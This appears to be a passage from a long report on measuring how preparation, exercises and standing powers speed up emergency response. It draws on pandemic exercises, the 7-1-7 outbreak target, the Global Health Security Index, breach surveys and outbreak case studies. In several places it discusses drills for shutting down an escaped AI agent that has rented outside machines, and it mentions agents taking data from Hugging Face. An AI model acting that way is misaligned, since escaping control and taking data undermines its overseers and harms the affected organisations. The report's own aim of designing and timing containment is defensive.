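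Exercises don't have to be realistic to teach well. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed a method in which hospital staff move figures representing patients around a board. They found that it had many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises and cost much less. An AI company could reasonably train its staff with cheap simulations and save live drills for measuring how long a shutdown takes.

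Real emergencies would be the best test, but there are few to compare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* gives this as a reason for measuring performance in exercises. It notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes of improvement but little systematic data.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

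In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day command-post exercise on pandemic influenza. More than 950 people took part, from ministries, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody practised detecting the disease or containing it early. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One of its 22 lessons was that social care might not cope with the patients hospitals would discharge to free up beds.

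The government acted on some of this. A new board oversaw the work, and officials drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. But from late 2018 officials paused much of the rest to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 they had finished acting on only eight of the 22 lessons.

Exercise Alice, a smaller tabletop held eight months before Cygnus, was closer to the Covid-19 threat because it dealt with MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. Four years later, ministers ordered people to stay at home without any plan for doing so.

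The US health department ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, ending with a four-day functional exercise that involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge. States were unsure how to request equipment, and the country could not quickly make enough masks and ventilators. The department described these problems in a draft report that October.

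All three problems came back within months. The White House put the health secretary in charge of the COVID-19 response in January 2020, then the vice-president in February, and in March gave the federal emergency management agency the job of coordinating operations. States competed with each other for masks. The Americans had a better excuse than the British, because the first confirmed US case came only about three months after the draft report. Nobody could have built a mask industry in that time, but officials could have settled who was in charge. South Korea had even less time after its December 2019 exercise and still used some of what it learned.

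Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both worked as exercises, because participants found weaknesses that later mattered. But there was no one with the money, authority and deadline to fix each weakness, and no second exercise to check that it had been fixed.

### The contacts an exercise leaves behind

Judging exercises by the number of completed lessons may undervalue them, because people who have met in an exercise can find each other faster in an emergency. HSToday notes that many Cyber Storm players first meet the people they would need in a crisis at the exercise. One of CISA's eight findings from 2024 is that established relationships are a key to effective coordination.

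*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa valued exercises partly for this reason. Countries that had trained together said this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is supposed to be the main purpose. If these ratings are right, studies that count the gaps found are measuring what exercises do least well.

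The evidence that exercises improve contacts between organisations is still mostly self-reported. Organisers could test it by calling each partner organisation three times at odd hours, a month before an exercise, a month after and a year after, and recording how long it takes to reach someone who can act. The last round of calls would show how many contacts survive when people change jobs.

### A drill that would produce usable numbers

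To measure how long it would take to stop an agent that has rented an outside machine, an AI developer could have a harmless script imitate such an agent on a real cloud account. The test would run at night without warning to the staff on duty, and only a few controllers and one manager at the cloud company would know about it. Software would log when each of the six stages ended, so nobody would have to estimate the times afterwards. The staff would then disconnect the real machine, which would cause little disruption if no customer depends on it. OpenAI could use such a test to check whether its teams really pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

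The developer would fix the worst delays and repeat the drill a few months later, changing the day and the agent's route so staff could not rely on remembering the answers. The times below are invented.

| Stage | First drill (minutes) | After fixes (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 40 | 38 |
| Recognise | 35 | 15 |
| Report | 20 | 5 |
| Decide | 60 | 10 |
| Execute | 15 | 14 |
| Verify | 90 | 88 |
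| Total | 260 | 170 |

In this example the response became 90 minutes faster, and 85 of them came from recognising, reporting and deciding. A clearer trigger and a duty officer with the power to stop the run could explain those savings. Verification now takes more than half of the total time, so the developer should work on it next. If the times normally vary by 20 minutes from night to night, the 50 minutes saved on the decision probably reflect a real improvement, while the 15 saved on reporting may be due to chance. Running the drill with two teams, and giving only one of them the fixes before the repeat, would help separate the effect of the fixes from that of practice.

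Staff who have been through several surprise drills may lose time asking whether a real alert is another drill. On 11 September 2001, the US air defence command was in the middle of an exercise when Boston's air traffic controllers called about a hijacking, and the person who answered asked whether it was real. The safest rule is for staff to treat every alert as real until the exercise controller says otherwise, and for the controller to have a phrase that stops the drill at once if a real incident begins.

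Numbers from one company would be more useful if others measured the same things. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that agencies and infrastructure operators need shared exercise criteria to prove they can act on a threat together. For shutdowns, the criteria could start with the six times in the table and require operators to switch off a machine. Britain's proposed NC12 would oblige data centres to rehearse shutdown orders, but an operator that only practised answering the minister's call would not know how long a shutdown takes.

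## How the effect of preparation is measured

A developer can time how long its staff take to stop an escaped agent, but it can't time how long the same staff would have taken on the same night without a plan. If T₁ is the response time with preparation and T₀ is the time without it, then

time saved = T₀ − T₁

An organisation responds to a given incident either with preparation or without it, so anyone who claims that preparation saved time has to estimate how long the response would have taken without it. They usually do this by comparing the response with one from a different incident, a different organisation or an earlier year. The comparison works only if preparation is the main difference between the two cases.

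### What else can make a response look faster or slower

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. An organisation that can afford to write and rehearse a plan can usually also afford a night shift, better monitors and more engineers. It may respond faster than a poorer organisation even if it never uses the plan.

Differences in incident severity can make preparation look more or less effective than it is. A severe incident takes longer to contain, but people also drop other work to deal with it. Organisations that are attacked often have more reason to prepare, so well-prepared organisations may face the hardest incidents and look slow.

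When there are only a few incidents to compare, luck matters a lot, such as when an incident starts. An alert at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday reaches people at their desks, but OpenAI's agents began taking data from Hugging Face early on a Saturday.

A subtler problem is that better detection can move the recorded start of an incident. Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on day 0, but the company's logs go back only to day 20. Staff notice the intruder on day 30 and remove it on day 32, so they record a response time of 12 days. The company then buys better monitors and keeps its logs for longer. In the next, similar incident, staff notice the intruder on day 10, remove it on day 12 and trace it back to day 0. They again record 12 days, although the true response time has fallen from 32 days to 12. Better monitors also find minor incidents that previously went uncounted, which can make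 the average response look faster even if staff work the same way as before.

### Comparisons that come closer

A before-and-after comparison is much more convincing with a second group that did not change. Suppose ten cloud companies set up duty desks for AI incidents, and their average takedown time falls from 50 hours to 20. Over the same period, ten similar companies without desks improve from 48 hours to 36, perhaps because everyone bought better tools. The estimated effect of the desks is

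(50 − 20) − (48 − 36) = 18 hours

rather than 30. This assumes that the first ten companies would also have improved by 12 hours without the desks. Researchers can partly check the assumption by looking at whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years.

A comparison group would make it easier to judge the effect of Nigeria's outbreak fund. In February 2019 the country's disease control agency set up a standing fund so that investigators no longer had to wait for money. According to *Impact of a Newly Established Revolving Outbreak Investigation Fund on Timeliness* (2022), the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2. The median time to notify the agency stayed at 1 day, and the median time to verify the outbreak stayed at 0 days. This is some evidence that the fund caused the faster response, because a general improvement at the agency might have shortened those steps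 too, though they had little room to get shorter. But only 8 outbreaks came after the change, against 25 before it, and the two periods overlap by several months. If officials chose which outbreaks received money during the overlap, they may have picked the easier or more alarming ones.

*Staggered adoption* is a stronger design. Organisations receive the same measure at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Ideally the order is random, because organisations that volunteer to go first tend to be the most motivated. Thailand introduced a new way of timing outbreak responses in one of its 13 health regions in 2024 and trained the others in January 2025. Researchers could compare that region with the rest during 2024, although a single region is a small sample.

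Researchers can also compare each incident that had a plan with a similar one that did not. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics* shows how this can go wrong. It describes a fall in response time from 14 days to 3 as an improvement that followed investment in training, but the first figure is for a cholera outbreak and the second for a meningitis outbreak in the same year. A fair comparison would match incidents on facts known at the start, such as the disease, the place and the number of early cases, and not on the final number of cases, because a fast response makes that number smaller.

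In a timed drill, organisers can choose at random which of two teams gets the new plan, which is almost never possible in a real emergency. But a faster drill may not mean a faster response in a real incident, when customers are angry and the evidence is unclear.

All these designs need enough incidents to detect an effect. If takedown times typically differ from their average by 20 hours, researchers would need about 20 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-hour difference between the group averages. Only five of the AI agent incidents of 2026 have usable dates.

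### The 7-1-7 target

Public-health agencies have more to work with, because many of them now time outbreaks in the same way. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US disease control agency, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. Health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within 1 day. The authority should then complete seven early actions within another 7 days:

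- start an investigation
- analyse the spread and assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- begin treating patients and preventing infection in health facilities
- begin countermeasures in the affected communities
- begin informing and involving the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

Several of these actions only start a process, so an agency can meet the target while the outbreak is still growing. The target therefore covers the early part of response time but not containment.

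*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Target | Events that met it | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 22 (54%) | 6 days |
| Notify within 1 day | 29 (71%) | Same day |
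| Complete early response within 7 days | 20 (49%) | 8 days |
| All three | 11 (27%) | |

In 80% of events, someone took the first action within a day of notification, but fewer than half of the events had all the actions complete within a week. Results also varied widely by type of disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did. The median early response took 3 days for the fevers and 31 days for the vaccine-preventable diseases. A country could therefore look better prepared in a year when it had more Lassa fever than measles, even if it hadn't changed anything.

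Officials also named 129 bottlenecks. The most common one in detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification most often failed because whoever found the outbreak did not tell the right authority, and the response most often lacked money or other resources. Only one of the 129 was an inadequate risk assessment or preparedness plan. But the most common reason officials gave for a fast response was that a coordinated response mechanism already existed. Both results are the judgements of officials reviewing their own work. Each country also chose which events to include, so the percentages don't describe outbreaks in general.

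Newer studies are larger but have similar problems. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Among events with the dates needed to assess each target, 85% met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target. Half of the 827 events with complete dates met all three. Across all 1,435 events, the share would be 29% if every event with missing dates had failed and 71% if every one had succeeded. Thailand's result looks much better than the 27% in the earlier study, but two-thirds of the Thai events involved a single patient, and the countries differ in many other ways.

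*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that 71% of 134 events in Liberia met the detection target. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) reports that only 39% of vaccine-preventable outbreaks across several countries met the response target, which fits the earlier finding of slower responses to these diseases. The alliance promotes the target, and countries choose whether to contribute data to its global figures.

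Results from studies that use other definitions can't simply be combined with these. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) covered 83 outbreaks in Africa in 2024 and found that countries detected about 40% of them on time. But it set the limit at under 3 days instead of 7, and it counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility, whether or not anyone there recognised the outbreak.

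Adopting the target can change how completely officials record dates. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that in South Sudan, two of the nine outbreaks before adoption that researchers could assess had complete dates, compared with seven of nine afterwards. If officials used to record dates mainly when a response went well, more complete records would make performance appear to fall. None of these studies had a comparison group that could show whether adopting 7-1-7 sped up responses.

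### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Another approach is to score countries' preparedness in advance and then see how they fare in an emergency. The best-known score is the Global Health Security Index. The US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The index used 140 questions to rate 195 countries from 0 to 100, and the United States came first with 83.5.

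The measured effect of preparation can depend on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to report more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report fewer deaths.

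Countries rated as better prepared initially reported more COVID-19 deaths, partly because they had more laboratories and more complete death records. They also tend to have older populations, and *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* adds that the epidemic reached them earlier. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that the link between scores and deaths reversed once researchers corrected for incomplete records.

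*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) also adjusted for under-reporting and age, in 177 countries, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did find a link. They took each country's *excess deaths*, the number above what would have been normal, and divided it by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

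mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at each age × people of that age)

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as expected from the country's age structure. After adjusting for national income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A 20-point gap between two countries therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.84 in the ratio, nearly half the world average of 1.79.

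The two papers used death estimates from the same institute, so their disagreement must come partly from how they analyzed them. Bollyky and colleagues separated infections from the risk of dying once infected. If preparation reduced each by 10%, deaths would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9²), and a study of total deaths might detect an effect that was too small to see in either part. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more conditions, including body weight, air pollution and altitude. This removes more alternative explanations but could also remove some of the effect of a good health system. The edition of the index probably doesn't matter, since Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same result with the 2019 and 2021 scores.

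The weakest part of the favourable result is the death estimates. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. They argue that those models depend more on officially reported deaths, which are least reliable in poorly prepared countries. That is a fair point, but the institute's model fills gaps using other characteristics of each country. If those characteristics are correlated with preparedness, the model may have created some of the link. Ledesma and colleagues also ran 57 tests, so they required a p-value below 0.0009 for significance, but the p-value for the overall score was 0.0015. This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that preparation is effective in reducing deaths. Some of the paper's authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

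Wealth could explain much of what remains. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the scores partly measure how rich and well governed a country is, but it does not prove that preparation had no effect, because splitting a small sample makes any link harder to detect.

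Even a reliable link between the index and deaths would be weak evidence about response time, because vaccines, hospitals and public trust all affected the death toll long after the first response. A government could detect its first case within a day, lift restrictions too early and lose thousands of people a year later. The index also relies on public information, which can show that a plan exists but not how fast people carry it out. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between deaths and the index's measure of whether countries exercise their plans.

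Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, came closer to measuring speed. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had found a case. Counting from the end of December, the best-prepared group took a median of 26 days, the middle group 30 and the least prepared 27, though that group had only two countries. The risk of infected travellers arriving from China explained most of the variation, and preparedness scores explained very little. However, nobody knows when the virus reached each country, so one that took 40 days to find a case may have missed the virus for a month or found it the day after it arrived.

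### What breach surveys can show

The best-known evidence in cybersecurity comes from IBM, which has published an annual report on the cost of data breaches for two decades and often credits tested response plans with large savings. In the 2023 edition, organisations with a response team and a tested plan took 252 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 306 days for those with neither.

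Most of that 54-day gap probably arose because organisations with tested response plans also had better monitoring and more staff, not because of the plans themselves. The average breach lasted 247 days, with 183 to identify it and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. A plan used only after a breach is found would have to eliminate most of the containment phase to save 54 days. Rehearsals may, however, have taught some people to recognise a breach sooner.

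Another problem is that all 602 organisations in the latest edition had suffered a breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The sample therefore leaves out companies that stopped an attack before losing any data, and their preparation may have worked best.

This can even make preparation look harmful. Suppose attackers target 100 prepared and 100 unprepared companies, and half the attacks on each group are easy to stop. The unprepared companies take 100 days to deal with each easy attack and 300 days for each hard one, an average of 200. The prepared companies stop every easy attack before it becomes a breach and take 240 days to deal with each hard one. In a survey of breaches, the prepared companies would appear 40 days slower, although they did better against both kinds of attack.

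The security company Cycode notes that the 2026 edition compared 30 factors that raise or lower the cost of a breach. The largest saving, about $254,000, was associated with building security checks into software development. Companies that do this probably also take many of the other measures that lower costs, so the savings can't be added together, and adopting one measure may not save the listed amount. Cost is also a poor substitute for time, because it includes lost customers and legal fees.

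Insurers are better placed to study this, because they also know which customers had no breach. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers about their security with their insurance claims. It estimated how likely a company was to have an incident, but did not measure how long the response took. Customers may also exaggerate their preparations to get a cheaper policy.

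An insurer could run a much better test by requiring a rehearsed response plan at each customer's next renewal. Policies renew in different months, so the requirement would take effect for customers at different times for reasons unrelated to their security. The insurer could then compare the response times of customers already subject to the requirement with those of customers not yet subject to it.

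### The times an AI incident report should record

Researchers could use the same designs for AI incidents if developers recorded the necessary times. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion leaves some of them out, such as when staff understood the alert of 19 July. A useful report would give the following times, in a stated time zone:

- the earliest unauthorised action that investigators can find, and how far back the logs go
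- the first alert or human report, even if nobody acted on it
- when someone concluded that it was an incident
- when the news reached a person who could order a stop, and when it reached each affected outside organisation
- when that person gave the order
- when the order took effect on each system
- the last known activity, and when checks confirmed that it had stopped

Investigators often discover that an incident began earlier than they first thought, so the report should keep the original start time alongside any revised one. Researchers could then see when a response time is longer only because a better investigation found an earlier start.

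The report should also state which plans, powers and contacts existed before the incident, and which ones staff used. Developers would need to record the same times for false alarms and near-misses. Otherwise, if a company stops most of its agents within minutes, the data would cover only its worst cases.

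## Outbreaks in which preparation did or did not save time

Few AI incidents have complete timelines, but investigators have reconstructed several disease outbreaks in enough detail to show what officials had prepared and when they acted. Their accounts allow comparisons between years or countries.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain

Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, and moving infected animals between farms can spread it across a country in days. Britain had outbreaks in 2001 and 2007, and Iain Anderson led an official review after each.

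*Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (Anderson, 2002) describes a slow first response to the outbreak in Britain. On 19 February 2001, a vet reported sick pigs at an abattoir in Essex. Samples reached the government's laboratory that evening but sat there overnight because nobody read the email announcing them. The laboratory reported a positive result at 1:50 p.m. the next day. A national ban on moving animals took effect at 5 p.m. on 23 February, three days after the positive result. The disease reached 2,026 premises, and more than six million animals died in the culls. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) put the cost at over £8 billion.

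In 2007 the laboratory confirmed foot and mouth disease at about 5:50 p.m. on Friday 3 August, and the ban came the same day. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that the government's crisis committee met about three hours after the result. In the 2001 outbreak, the committee first met after 31 days, when there were already 479 cases. The 2007 outbreak reached eight premises.

The ban came faster in 2007 because the trigger had been agreed beforehand, so nobody had to argue for a ban on a Friday evening. In November 2002 the government had promised a national ban as soon as a first case was confirmed, according to Hansard (2002), the record of debates in Parliament. In 2001 the state's vets had believed they lacked the support for so drastic a step. Anderson had some sympathy with them, but concluded that an earlier ban would have been justified.

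The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told MPs that a ban on 20 February, three days earlier, would have cut the epidemic to between a third and a half of its actual size. Government epidemiologists estimated that the virus reached 19 more farms in the seven hours between the signing of the order and its start, a delay that came entirely from carrying out a decision already made.

But in 2001 the virus also had a long time to spread before officials knew about it. It probably reached a pig farm in Northumberland by about 7 February, in illegally imported meat, and the farmer did not report it. It then got into sheep, which often show no symptoms. About 25,000 sheep passed through one market in Cumbria while the virus may have been there, and dealers took them all over the country. By the time the laboratory confirmed the first case, at least 57 farms in 16 counties had the disease.

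Woolhouse's estimate implies that an immediate ban would still have left about 675 to 1,013 infected premises, 84 to 127 times as many as in 2007. The late ban therefore explains roughly a factor of two or three of the difference. The rest must be due to the head start from silent spread, the sheep and other differences between the outbreaks.

The 2007 outbreak was also an easy test of preparation. The virus leaked from a laboratory site in Surrey, where livestock are sparse, and the first cattle probably caught it on 26 July. Their owner noticed something wrong three days later and called the authorities on 2 August. The inexperienced vet who came hesitated over sending samples, which delayed the response by a few hours, but Anderson found that the delay made no difference because the disease was not spreading at the time.

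The new plan did not improve verification that the outbreak was over. On 8 September the government declared it over, and three days later a farmer reported another suspected case. Six of the eight infected premises were found in this second phase. Genetic analysis suggested that investigators had missed an infected farm between the two phases. In July 2026, OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its tests too early.

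The outbreak also did not show that the plan would work on a larger scale. Officials expected a local control centre to need about 70 staff, but the one in Surrey had more than 400 at its busiest. Only one trained regional director was available on the first day, and that person had received one day's training. Before 2001, the government had planned for ten infected premises at once, and the European Commission had judged Britain the best prepared country in the Community.

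The Dutch experience supports the narrower claim that preparation speeds up decisions. After a swine fever epidemic in 1997, the Netherlands rewrote and tested its plans. It restricted animal movements on 21 February 2001, the day after Britain confirmed its first case of foot-and-mouth disease. The disease still arrived a month later, probably in calves that had mixed with British sheep at a stopping point in France.

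### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. Doctors at a private hospital treated him for malaria, then isolated and tested him when the treatment failed. On 23 July, the day he was diagnosed, the authorities opened an Ebola emergency centre.

Nigeria built its Ebola response on the national emergency centre it had run for polio since October 2012, in which one manager was in charge of staff from many organisations. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) reports that the centre's deputy manager took over the Ebola response and brought colleagues along. The polio programme also supplied experienced field workers and a way of tracking them by mobile phone. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) counts 25 World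 Health Organization (WHO) polio staff who moved in from other states.

Responders followed 894 contacts and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and nobody fell ill after 31 August. By 1 October the region had 7,178 reported cases, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

That contrast exaggerates the effect of the polio centre. In Guinea the virus spread for weeks before anyone identified it, whereas Nigeria's outbreak began with one known patient and a government already on alert. Senegal and Mali, which also had imported cases, are a fairer comparison. WHO's *Successful Ebola responses in Nigeria, Senegal and Mali* (2015) reports one case in Senegal and eight in Mali. All three countries had good laboratories and set up emergency centres, so a converted polio centre was evidently not essential.

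Senegal may also have been lucky. Althaus, Low and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* that, at the rates of spread in the three worst-hit countries, a single undetected patient would start an outbreak only 34% to 60% of the time.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for Nigeria. The traveller infected 12 people, including nine health workers who caught the virus before anyone knew what he had. Those 12 people infected only five others, who infected two more. In Liberia and Sierra Leone, each patient was infecting 1.5 to 2 people on average, and at that rate the 12 would have infected 18 to 24. Isolation and contact tracing very probably explain the difference, although chance could have contributed because the numbers are so small. The traveller's stay in a private hospital may also have helped by keeping him out of a more crowded public one.

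The number of days the polio centre saved is harder to estimate. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* (Fasina, Shittu and colleagues, 2014) simulated responses starting between 3 and 50 days after the traveller arrived. A start on day 3 produced an outbreak of about the real size, and later starts produced larger ones. But the simulations assume that the response cuts the time to diagnosis from five days to one and makes patients in hospital 80% less infectious. They therefore estimate how much a delay in effective measures would enlarge the outbreak, but don't test whether the polio centre made those measures start sooner.

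Shuaib and colleagues report that, despite the Ebola centre, money arrived late and an isolation ward was delayed because few health workers would staff it. WHO says that the government paid out quickly. The report of late money is more believable, because Faisal Shuaib ran the centre and had little reason to invent problems with it. His paper's praise for the centre deserves some caution because he ran it. Oleribe, Crossey and Taylor-Robinson (2015), in *Nigerian response to the 2014 Ebola viral disease outbreak*, also credit public education and a training programme for disease investigators.

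### South Korea's COVID-19 tests

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. Afterwards, the government created a standing power to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, without the usual full review.

South Korea's disease control agency also held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019, about a Korean family who caught an unidentified pneumonia on a trip to China. Experts worked out how to identify and test for an unknown virus. Lee Sang-won, an agency official, later told Reuters that the choice of scenario had been luck, but that the exercise saved a lot of time in developing a test and finding cases. He did not say how many days it saved.

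The first real case came five weeks after the exercise. On 27 January, when the country had four known cases, officials met with more than 20 companies, asked them to make tests and promised fast approval. The first commercial kit received approval eight days later.

| Event in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First emergency approval of any test | 4 February | 4 February |
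| First emergency approval of a commercial kit | 4 February (day 15) | 12 March (day 52) |

South Korea approved a commercial COVID-19 test kit 37 days sooner than the United States, but its new legal power cannot be the whole reason, because the United States had a similar power. Congress had created it in 2004, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tests, had used it during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The FDA approved a test from the US disease control agency on the same day that South Korea approved its kit, but many state laboratories could not use the US test because one component was faulty.

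The American emergency rules even added a delay. Hospital laboratories normally developed and used their own tests without FDA approval, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed that approval for a coronavirus test. The FDA did not relax this requirement until 29 February. A standing authority can therefore slow a response if it requires permission for something that people could previously do without it.

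South Korea's advantage seems to have come from combining the power with early contact with manufacturers. It also had a strong diagnostics industry and had recently been through a frightening MERS outbreak, which may have made officials and companies act quickly regardless of the law. The comparison cannot separate these influences.

Fast approval risks letting bad tests reach the market. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior review. It tightened the rules in May after many of the tests proved unreliable.

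The extra tests did not prevent a large outbreak in South Korea. On 18 February doctors identified a patient in Daegu who belonged to a church where the virus had already spread widely, and by the end of the month the country was finding hundreds of cases a day. Having enough tests helped officials find out how far the virus had spread and isolate people. Contact tracing, masks and public cooperation also helped control the outbreak, so the number of infections that the early approval prevented is unknown.

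### WHO's slow declaration and its emergency fund

The epidemic that reached Lagos had probably begun in Guinea in December 2013. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later. By then there had been more than 1,700 reported cases and 900 deaths. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity running treatment centres in the region, had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control.

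When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, WHO already had the power to declare an international public health emergency and had used it for influenza in 2009. The international rules require an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response, but set no minimum number of cases or deaths. WHO's director-general decides after hearing from a committee. Critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the danger in 2009, and some of its officials worried in 2014 that a declaration would harm the affected countries' economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking later called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable.

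Declaring the emergency sooner might have saved much less than 138 days, because a declaration brings no money, beds or staff by itself. Reported cases doubled about every four weeks in the eight weeks after early August, so treatment centres would have faced about half as many patients if they had opened four weeks earlier. An earlier declaration could have achieved this only if donors had responded to it just as quickly.

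In 2015 WHO's member states set up a Contingency Fund for Emergencies so that the organisation could start work before donors answered an appeal. The fund can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, and more later. WHO decides when to use it, so it does not depend on an international declaration or a fixed number of deaths, unlike the World Bank's pandemic insurance.

WHO announced $1 million from the fund on the day the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak, 8 May 2018, and another $1 million on the day Uganda declared one in January 2025. In 2014, WHO and the affected countries launched their $100 million appeal more than four months after the outbreak was first announced. That gap overstates the time the fund saves, because an appeal is not a payment and WHO had already sent some staff to Guinea in March. The fund removes the wait for donors, which varies between outbreaks.

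Fast funding did not reliably keep outbreaks small. The Congolese outbreak of May 2018 ended in July after 54 cases, with the help of a vaccine that had not been available in 2014. A few days later, another outbreak began in the east of the country. The fund again paid out early and responders had the same vaccine, but the outbreak lasted almost two years and caused 3,470 cases. Armed groups attacked health workers, and many residents distrusted the health workers. The fund sped up the first payments but not the declaration of an international emergency, which WHO made after 350 days. Its committee had advised against declaring one three times.

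### Time saved in the four cases

| Measure | Stage | Time saved | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on moving animals at the first confirmed case | Decide | About 3 days compared with 2001 | Strong for the faster decision; weak for its share of the smaller outbreak |
| Nigeria's polio emergency centre | Decide and execute | Unknown | Moderate that it helped; weak that Nigeria needed it |
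| South Korea's emergency approval of tests | Decide | 37 days for commercial kits compared with the United States | Strong for the dates; weak for the legal power as the cause |
| South Korea's December 2019 exercise | Recognise and execute | Unknown | Weak: mainly the judgement of an official involved |
| WHO's power to declare an international emergency | Decide | None evident in 2014 | Strong that the power alone did not ensure speed |
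| WHO's emergency fund | Execute | The wait for donors, probably days to weeks | Moderate for faster payments; weak for smaller outbreaks |
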